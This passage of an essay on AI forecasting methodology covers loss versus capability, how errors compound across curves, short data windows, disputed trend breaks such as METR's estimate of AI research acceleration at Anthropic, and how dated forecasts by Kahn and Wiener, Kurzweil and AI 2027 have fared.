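| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models gained 10 points with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at practically the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. (Companies measure loss with their own code, so the table can't show whether Claude or GPT models predict text better.)

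A forecaster who followed only OpenAI's loss curve would have missed most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost three years apart but differed little in loss. He concludes that the progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training, the stages after pretraining.

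Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress loss leaves out. He studied 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 whose developers let anyone download them. He fitted

capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this type overall. About half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. The result was similar for loss on code, web pages and other text, which reduces the concern that OpenAI's curve reflects its choice of code as test data.

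Ivanov's rate may not apply to the leading private models. If the two indexes use comparable points, the Sonnets gained about 15 points a year at nearly constant loss, more than twice that rate. Companies introduced reasoning models during the same period, so gains from post-training may come in bursts instead of following a steady curve.

The two chief scientists disagree less than the examples suggest. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki had listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

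Their exchange also shows that the curves affect each other. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, then catch up very quickly once the limit ended. A forecaster therefore can't hold one curve flat and assume the others continue as before.

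### How errors combine

Multiplying curves also combines their errors. If A and B are the errors in two projections, measured as logarithms, the error in their product is A + B, and its variance is

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose two projections are each typically off by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product of the projections is typically off by a factor of 4.7. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 6.7, and with perfect correlation it is 9.

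AI's curves share many causes. If investors lost interest, companies would spend less on training runs, chip factories and experiments at the same time. An analyst who assumed that the errors in each curve were independent would therefore give far too narrow a range. Treating the agreement between Moore's and Wright's laws as independent confirmation would lead to the same mistake.

Covariance can also be negative, which makes the total more predictable than its parts. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, but companies made up for it by spending more, and training compute kept growing. A forecaster who only needs to know how much compute the next few training runs will use may do better to extend the total directly. Splitting it into spending and chip performance becomes more useful when one of them approaches a limit that the other can't make up for.

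The largest source of uncertainty in forecasts of effective compute is the rate of algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× for training compute implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 for yearly growth. The 2× to 50× interval for algorithms implies about 1.26, so algorithms account for 99% of the combined variance if the errors are independent. The first interval covers only the past growth rate, so it understates the uncertainty about the future, but algorithms would still dominate if it were several times wider. Better measurements of training compute would therefore hardly narrow the forecast.

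Critics of decomposition also object that every extra curve brings extra assumptions. Tests on past data partly support them, since adding variables has often made technology forecasts worse, but those models had to estimate a coefficient for each new variable from limited data. Splitting compute into spending and operations per dollar needs no coefficients, because compute is by definition the product of the two. The objection is much stronger against Cotra's weights for her anchors, or against Whitfill's assumption that experiments alone determine the pace of algorithmic progress, because in both cases the forecaster supplies a relationship that the data can't confirm.

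Models can hide uncertainty as well as add to it. Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the compute that TAI would need, but single best-guess curves for algorithms, prices and spending, with more cautious and more aggressive versions as alternatives. Single values can distort the date. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to grow 2× or 8× a year, growing a thousandfold takes 10.0 years at the slow rate and 3.3 at the fast rate, an average of 6.6, but only 5.0 years at the middle rate of 4×. Slow growth delays the date by more than fast growth brings it forward, so a forecaster who uses only the middle rate overlooks the chance of a much later date.

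Forecasters can combine several curves by simulation. They draw a growth rate for each curve from its range, correlating the draws for curves that share causes, and calculate the resulting date. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of dates instead of one year. The correlations are still guesses, but other people can see them and try different ones.

A forecasting tournament provided a test of how much the inputs matter. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants included superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. They predicted several of the quantities that Cotra had projected, including spending on the largest training run. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), the institute put their median answers into her model without changing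 its structure. The median date for TAI moved to about 2090, some 40 years later than in Cotra's original report.

At least one of the superforecasters' inputs, spending, turned out to be too low. Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost about $100 million by 2030, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Because the forecast came in parts, this error showed up within about a year, whereas a prediction that only gave 2090 as the date for TAI would have gone untested for decades.

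## Short stretches of data mistaken for trends

A model that combines several curves needs a growth rate for each one. A rate estimated from only the last year or two of data can be far from the long-run rate, even if the trend hasn't changed.

### Two years against twenty

Suppose a quantity grows by 0.50 a year on average, measured in natural logarithms, so that it doubles every 1.4 years. Random shocks with a standard deviation of 0.24 push each year's growth above or below that average. (Farmer and Lafond found these values for transistors, except that their series was a falling cost.) A forecaster who averages n yearly changes gets an estimate of the growth rate with a standard error of

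0.24 / √n

| Window | Estimated growth rate | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.9 to 2.7 years |
| 2 years | 0.50 ± 0.17 | 1.0 to 2.1 years |
| 5 years | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 1.1 to 1.8 years |
| 20 years | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 1.3 to 1.6 years |

The ranges cover one standard deviation in each direction, so about a third of windows fall outside them.

Comparing one short window with another is even less reliable. Even if the true rate never changes, there is a 21% chance that measured growth over two years will be at least 50% faster than over the previous two, and a 9% chance that it will be at least twice as fast. Such false accelerations are probably more common in real data, since fast years tended to follow one another in Farmer and Lafond's records.

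People also tend to look at a window because something unusual happened in it. A given two-year window has only a 7% chance of showing growth at least 50% above the true rate. But someone who follows ten independent series has a 52% chance of seeing at least one that looks that fast, and people will write about that series. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days and OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute both described bursts of growth that didn't last.

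### Release dates and market share

Even without random shocks, a short window can mislead because new products arrive in steps. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of tests, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Steady progress adds a constant number of points a year, so the index behaves like a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Over shorter periods, the scores of successive record holders give very different rates.

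| From one record to a later one | Period | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex | December 11 – February 5 | 1.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5 Pro | February 5 – April 23 | 5.5 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | April 23 – June 9 | 0.8 | 6 |
| The whole half-year | December 11 – June 9 | 7.4 | 15 |

Progress seemed to have nearly doubled its pace in April 2026 and to have stalled in June, but over the whole half-year it was almost exactly on trend. Measurement error could explain much of the difference, because each recent score is uncertain by about three points either way, which is equal to two and a half months of progress.

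The growth rate of a total can also rise while each part grows at a constant rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualized 8× in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic 10×, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If OpenAI always grows 3.5× a year and Anthropic 10×, and Anthropic starts with a tenth of the combined revenue, the total grows 4.2× in the first year, 5.1× in the second and 6.6× in the third.

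Annualizing a single quarter exaggerates any surge. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81× in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled during that quarter (3⁴ = 81). If it had grown 2.5× instead, the annualized rate would have been 39×.

### The speed-up of 2024

Some changes in growth rate do last. Using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best scores on its index, then two lines that meet at a date when the growth rate changes. The best-fitting date was April 8, 2024. The best scores rose 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of 85%, which Epoch rounds to 90% in its headline.

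The size and date of the speed-up are both uncertain. The 90% interval for its size runs from 1.3× to 3.1×, and the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. The whole analysis depends on only 17 data points, the models that set a new record during the four years.

METR's time horizon began to grow faster than its original pace of one doubling every seven months, or about 3.3× a year. METR's revised series, published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth since 2024 at about 10× a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months, and predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base and can't keep doing so once it takes a large share of their compute.

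Going from 3× to 10× a year roughly doubles the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI had estimated a smaller speed-up in METR's series, of 40% in October 2024. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than its size.

Estimates of recent growth in the time horizon are especially sensitive to single models. In the METR data that Epoch used, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 162 minutes on November 19, which implies a doubling time of 8.6 months. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes. Measuring from o3 to Opus 4.5 instead gives a doubling time of 4.4 months. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so the data are compatible with a doubling time of two months or of more than two years.

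In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this one estimate did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, it was ahead of Opus 4.6 by about six months of growth at the old pace. Anthropic estimated the new pace by splitting the trend at different models. With the split at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9×. With the split at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3×. The 4.3× estimate depends almost entirely on the two-month jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

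Todd considered four explanations, which lead to different forecasts:

- Mythos may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. Its later models should then return to the industry's trend.
- Anthropic may have trained an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. A jump of this kind brings future progress forward, but the company can't repeat it every few months.
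- Models may have learned general skills for working as agents, such as planning and correcting errors, that carry over from tasks of a few weeks to tasks of a few months. The faster pace should then continue.
- AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, in which case progress could keep speeding up.

Todd found the first two explanations most plausible. The effect described in the fourth looked too small. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the figure at about 1.6×. Research also needs compute, so Todd estimated that this gain would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2×. The timing didn't fit either, because Anthropic's researchers developed Mythos with the help of earlier, weaker models. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details secret.

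The public scores fit fairly well with the explanation that Anthropic was catching up. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best score rose at a rate of 23 points a year between November 24, 2025 and June 9, 2026, while the best score from any company rose at 17. Anthropic started that period three points behind the leader and ended it in the lead. Outsiders converted Mythos's score to Epoch's scale and found it was roughly on the industry's trend, but they used Anthropic's own data, so this wasn't an independent measurement.

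In autumn 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

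| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also plausible |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check METR's reasoning.

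The estimate revived the argument about catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's best score never rose at four times its original pace. Perhaps both changes had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the faster pace could last, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

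Others tried to separate a one-time jump from a change in the growth rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.6 times the old rate fits the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models seem to be versions of public ones, so those two add less evidence than entirely separate models would.

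There is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence that the whole industry sped up a second time. Someone forecasting the best model from any company should start from the industry's trend and treat a doubling of that pace as a serious possibility. Applying Anthropic's 1.9× to an industry that had already sped up in 2024 would be a mistake.

### Real breaks and temporary lulls

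Forecasters can also be too slow to accept a change. If they treat every change as noise until it is statistically significant, they will use the wrong rate for years after a real break. In the example with yearly noise of 0.24, if the growth rate rises by 85%, from 0.50 to 0.93, it takes about two and a half years of new data to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, even with the old rate known exactly. For a rise of 25%, it takes 29 years.

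*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that fell behind within weeks. The forecast was that agents would still fail about half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. By February of that year, Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's collection at least some of the time, and each of those 19 would take a person more than eight hours. With ten months of progress still to come, the forecast no longer seemed plausible to its author.

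A short period of slow progress can be as misleading as a short period of fast progress. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and almost a year later the record was only 126.5, set by Claude 3 Opus. At that pace, another 16 points would have taken nearly fifty years, but they took less than ten months. Todd notes that the faster trend began just when people were saying that larger training runs had stopped helping.

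The next lull may be in the size of the world's largest data center. Epoch AI expects it to barely grow until late 2027 and then return to its trend. Because this measure depends on a single site, it can stay flat while companies build larger ones, then jump when one opens. A chart that ends in mid-2027 could make it look as if companies had stopped expanding, even if construction was on schedule.

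A recovery after a flat stretch can look like a new, faster trend. Suppose a record doubles every year on average, but stays flat for eighteen months and catches up in the next six. It grows fourfold in those six months, an annualized rate of 16×, although the average over the two years is still 2× a year.

OpenAI's pretraining may have followed this pattern. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain the sudden improvement in its pretraining loss in 2026 without any help from AI systems doing research. The argument relies on public hints about OpenAI's training runs, and gw treats it as the default explanation.

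### Testing for a trend break

A claimed break in a trend should still appear when the start date changes. Epoch's analysis with data from 2021 gives a speed-up of 1.85×. Its later comparison gives 2.3×, with reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) gaining 14 points a year and other models gaining 6. The baseline is lower in the later comparison partly because it starts with GPT-4, just before the flat year. Both comparisons show a substantial speed-up, but its size depends on the start date. An equally simple check is to drop the newest point, which greatly changes the doubling time measured from o3 to Opus 4.5.

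Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the second line has to earn its place. Epoch AI used two scores that penalize extra parameters, the BIC and the similar Akaike information criterion (AIC). The break adds two parameters, a date and a second slope. The AIC charges 2 points for each, and the BIC charges ln 17, or 2.8. The second line improved the fit by about 9.2 points:

AIC: 9.2 − 2 × 2 = 5.2

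BIC: 9.2 − 2 × 2.8 ≈ 3.5

The break passes on both scores. Epoch calculates from BIC that the data favor two lines over one by a factor of 5.7. Someone who thought one such claim in ten was true should now give this one a 39% probability, and someone who started at 50% should now give it 85%. These scores may slightly overstate the evidence for the break, since Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the best.

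Other data series can help check an apparent trend if their errors would have different causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the capability index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress sped up on the first three but not on WeirdML. The first three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence of a speed-up in those fields than of a general one. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may miss skills that models have gained, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

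Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares records of real work inside AI companies with projections of METR's time-horizon trend from capability scores. At 80% reliability, the projected task length is 33 times the length OpenAI's models achieve on the company's internal work, which is a strong reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of ordinary research work. Naam also finds that the internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections imply, but four months is too short to establish a slower trend.

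A break in a trend is more believable if it has a known cause and the dates match. Reasoning models are the obvious cause of the 2024 speed-up, but OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after Epoch's best estimate of when the break occurred and just outside its 90% interval. Epoch's method may explain the mismatch. The first reasoning model scored 6.6 points above the previous record, but Epoch required its two trend lines to meet, which ruled out a sudden jump. The steeper line therefore had to start early to reach the higher scores.

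When the date of a break in a trend is uncertain, it is also easier to find a cause for it afterwards. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* favors a training method published in 2024 as the cause, and notes that the break in METR's data could be moved as late as the middle of that year to fit. If the date can move that far, almost any important development of the period could seem to be the cause.

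The best test of a claimed trend is data collected after the claim was made. Epoch AI simulated this test by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data, predicting the results of models released in the next six months, then adding one more observation and repeating. For the three series that sped up, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual series, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't show whether growth will continue at the new rate or keep accelerating.

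New data are becoming harder to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Todd, the longest task in METR's collection would take a person about 30 hours, but Mythos's scores elsewhere suggested a horizon of around 40 hours.

Epoch's index can still show whether the industry has sped up again. If its best score keeps rising 14 points a year, it will gain 7 points in six months. At 1.9 times that pace, it would gain 13. The 6-point difference is larger than the combined measurement error of two scores, about 4 points, so six months of new releases could be enough to distinguish the two rates. A badly timed release could still make the result unclear. A full year of data would be much safer, because the difference would be nearly 13 points.

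## How forecasts that named a year have fared

A few months of new data can test a claimed growth rate, but a forecast that names a year may go untested until that year arrives. The dated forecasts that have been scored most thoroughly are therefore old, and most are about technology in general.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 with a panel of eight experts. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the results for Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

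Each expert independently rated every forecast on a scale from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for one that might still come true, 4 for a wrong one, and 5 for an absurd one. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

This rule is fairly strict. If one judge gives a forecast a 1, five give it a 2 and two give it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, even though six of the eight judges thought it had come true.

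The panel judged about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst included two forecasts of human hibernation and one of mining with nuclear explosives. Broad wording helped the computing forecasts, since "pervasive business use of computers" would fit many outcomes. But forecasters in 1967 could also extend a steep and regular trend in computing, while they had no such trend for hibernation.

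Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true. Their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports this reading. They called those even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", or between 17% and 83% likely, so each innovation on the main list should have been more than 83% likely.

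It's harder to say whether 45% is a bad score, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to judge the same list for comparison.

### Kurzweil's 94% and his 7%

Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns predicts ever faster growth, described life in 2009 in detail in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he later counted 108 predictions in the book and graded them himself. He rated 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Together these make up 94.4% of the total.

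Another widely repeated accuracy score is 86%, based on 147 predictions. An outside reviewer checked the Wikipedia list cited for that figure and found that only 7% of the predictions on it had come true.

The 94% and 7% figures come from different lists, so they aren't directly comparable. But the 86% and 7% figures are meant to describe the same record. The gap between them comes from decisions about what the predictions meant, because it is too large to be a counting mistake.

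| Prediction | Why it could count as correct | Why it could count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will disappear by 2010 | Small processors had moved many of their functions into phones and other devices | People still used computers, and many of those devices were already on sale when he made the prediction in 2005 |
| Three-dimensional chips will be common in 2009 | Manufacturers were already stacking some circuits vertically | A 2008 market survey expected them to reach only 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015 |
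| People will commonly use translation software for phone calls in 2009 | Smartphone apps for this appeared at the end of 2009 | An app that has just appeared is not yet in common use |

A generous reading can also make a forecast worthless. If pocket devices count, Kurzweil's prediction about disappearing computers was already true when he made it.

Many of his predictions also combine several claims. For example, he wrote that people in 2009 would mainly use portable computers, which was right. He also wrote that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on or around their bodies. Suppose each prediction makes four independent claims and 60% of all claims are true. A grader who requires all four to be true will pass 13% of the predictions, and one who requires only one will pass 97%.

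When a trend is exponential, allowing a forecast to be "a few years" late excuses a larger error than it seems to. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast that comes true three years late was too high by a factor of eight on the date it named.

The 7% figure has weaknesses too. One person did the grading, with no panel to average out harsh or unusual readings. The same review gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several other futurists too vague to score. The reviewer took the futurists from a Wikipedia list but chose the more successful forecasters from memory, so the comparison between them is biased.

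A percentage of correct predictions also doesn't measure how difficult they were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in the review, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against other people's unlikely ones. Kurzweil's best-known success, his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to worldwide networks of information, was less surprising than it now seems. According to IEEE Spectrum, French households were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and exchange messages with strangers.

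### A wrong trend or a wrong inference

Some dated forecasts fail because the trend behind them was wrong. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. People's remaining life expectancy would then grow faster than they aged. But life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rise had not been speeding up. Even if the pace had doubled every decade, as his figures imply, the United States would have taken 23 years to go from 0.2 to a full year every year. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

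In other cases the trend holds, but the product or social change that the forecaster inferred from it doesn't follow. Chips kept getting smaller and cheaper, much as Kurzweil expected, but people carried one phone instead of wearing a dozen computers. He also expected software to do most teaching by 2009, leaving teachers to look after motivation and well-being. Kahn and Wiener's forecast that nuclear explosives would be used in mining didn't depend on a technical trend continuing, because the explosives already existed in 1967.

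In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September of that year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judges that this didn't happen, and questions whether it would have meant much. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it probably already wrote most of the code they added to the company's software.

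Better data would have corrected the forecast about life expectancy but not the one about wearable computers, which wrongly inferred people's behavior from a technical curve. Combining several technical curves doesn't make that inference more reliable unless one of them measures the outcome itself. Someone who wants to know when AI will speed up research should track the speed of research rather than the share of code that AI writes.

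### Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It gave no probability for the forecast. The phrase "we expect" suggests more than 50%, but in other statements the company said only that such systems "could" arrive by then.

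In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable. He assumed that the company meant a probability of about 50%. He proposed that the forecast would clearly be wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI was obviously unable to do virtually all AI research without human help, or to take over most other work that people can do remotely.

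He put the probability at about 6%, mainly because the date required much faster progress than existing trends implied. METR's time-horizon trend pointed to AI succeeding at 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026. He then worked backward from March 2027 to estimate what Anthropic should expect to see before then.

| Date | Engineering tasks inside the company that AI usually completes | Speed-up of research engineers |
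|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Those that take a person a day | 1.8× |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3× |
| September 2026 | Many months | 5× |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Not given |

Greenblatt's trend turned out to be too slow. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had an estimated time horizon of around 40 hours, already far above what he had expected by December.

It's less clear whether Anthropic was on schedule. The staff's estimate that Mythos made them four times as productive would put the company ahead of the June milestone, but Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6× would put it behind the March one. The milestones were supposed to show early who was right, but they can't while people disagree this much about the measurements.

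Both sides have changed their forecasts. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Greenblatt concluded that full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as he had thought (Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). In April 2026 he almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, because AI had begun to complete very large software projects whose results are easy to check (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). He called his new estimates unstable.

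Amodei became more cautious about the date. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away but "could also be considerably further out". Anthropic had expected powerful AI by early 2027, a date now near the early end of his range. He still argued from the trend. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if exponential progress continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He added that this was "not certain", although the trend had a ten-year record.

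By September, Amodei (2026) thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on companies to slow down.

### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose specific dates and numbers because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single year they considered most likely, and that their median dates were later.

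The scenario was easy to grade because it gave specific numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with their predictions. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI's effect on the speed of software research was also smaller than predicted.

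Overall, they found that progress on the numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 their preliminary estimate had risen to 75%. The 65% figure also depends on grading choices, since it gives equal weight to each category of prediction, whereas averaging the individual predictions gives 75% and taking their median gives 84%. METR's time horizon was on schedule when they compared it with their model, but at two-thirds of the predicted pace when they compared it with an incorrectly drawn graph of the model that had been published.

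Their dates moved earlier during 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The forecasts changed little in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The method extrapolates from the time the speed-up minus one takes to double, so a programmer who works 1.6 times as fast with AI today would work 2.2 times as fast after one doubling.

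Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather do its research with AI alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

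They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model had given that result less than a 4% chance for November 2026. They then projected the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
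| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's main model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates are within about a year and a half of each other, but they are less independent than they look. Most depend on recent data from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate, which could plausibly be as low as 1.3× or as high as 3×. If METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the speed-up applies on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution could be from 1.2× (1.3^0.8) to 2.4× (3^0.8). A contribution of 1.2× would be much less reason to change the forecast.

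METR also warned that much of the evidence it had to redact could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons METR's estimate fell to 1.4× when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than other developers' models.

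If a measured result had less than a 4% chance under a model, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model. They had some reason to, because METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But a forecast shift of a year or more after one noisy estimate could easily reverse. Lifland's group published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

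Forecasters can have good reason to change a date, but if they use all the available evidence, other people shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. Greenblatt moved his forecasts later and then earlier, and each time he named the evidence. Kurzweil postponed his date for unlimited life expectancy by more than a year for each year that passed, so the direction of his next change was predictable.

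### The case for naming a year

Forecasters who name a year can be proven wrong and learn from it. Because Lifland and Kokotajlo had published numbers, they discovered that progress was slower than their scenario implied. Microsoft's early leaders had a remarkably accurate picture of the future of computing, but they left the dates too vague to score. Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but wished it had also given a probability and earlier milestones.

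With a probability attached, a forecast can be scored without anyone deciding whether it was "essentially correct". The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

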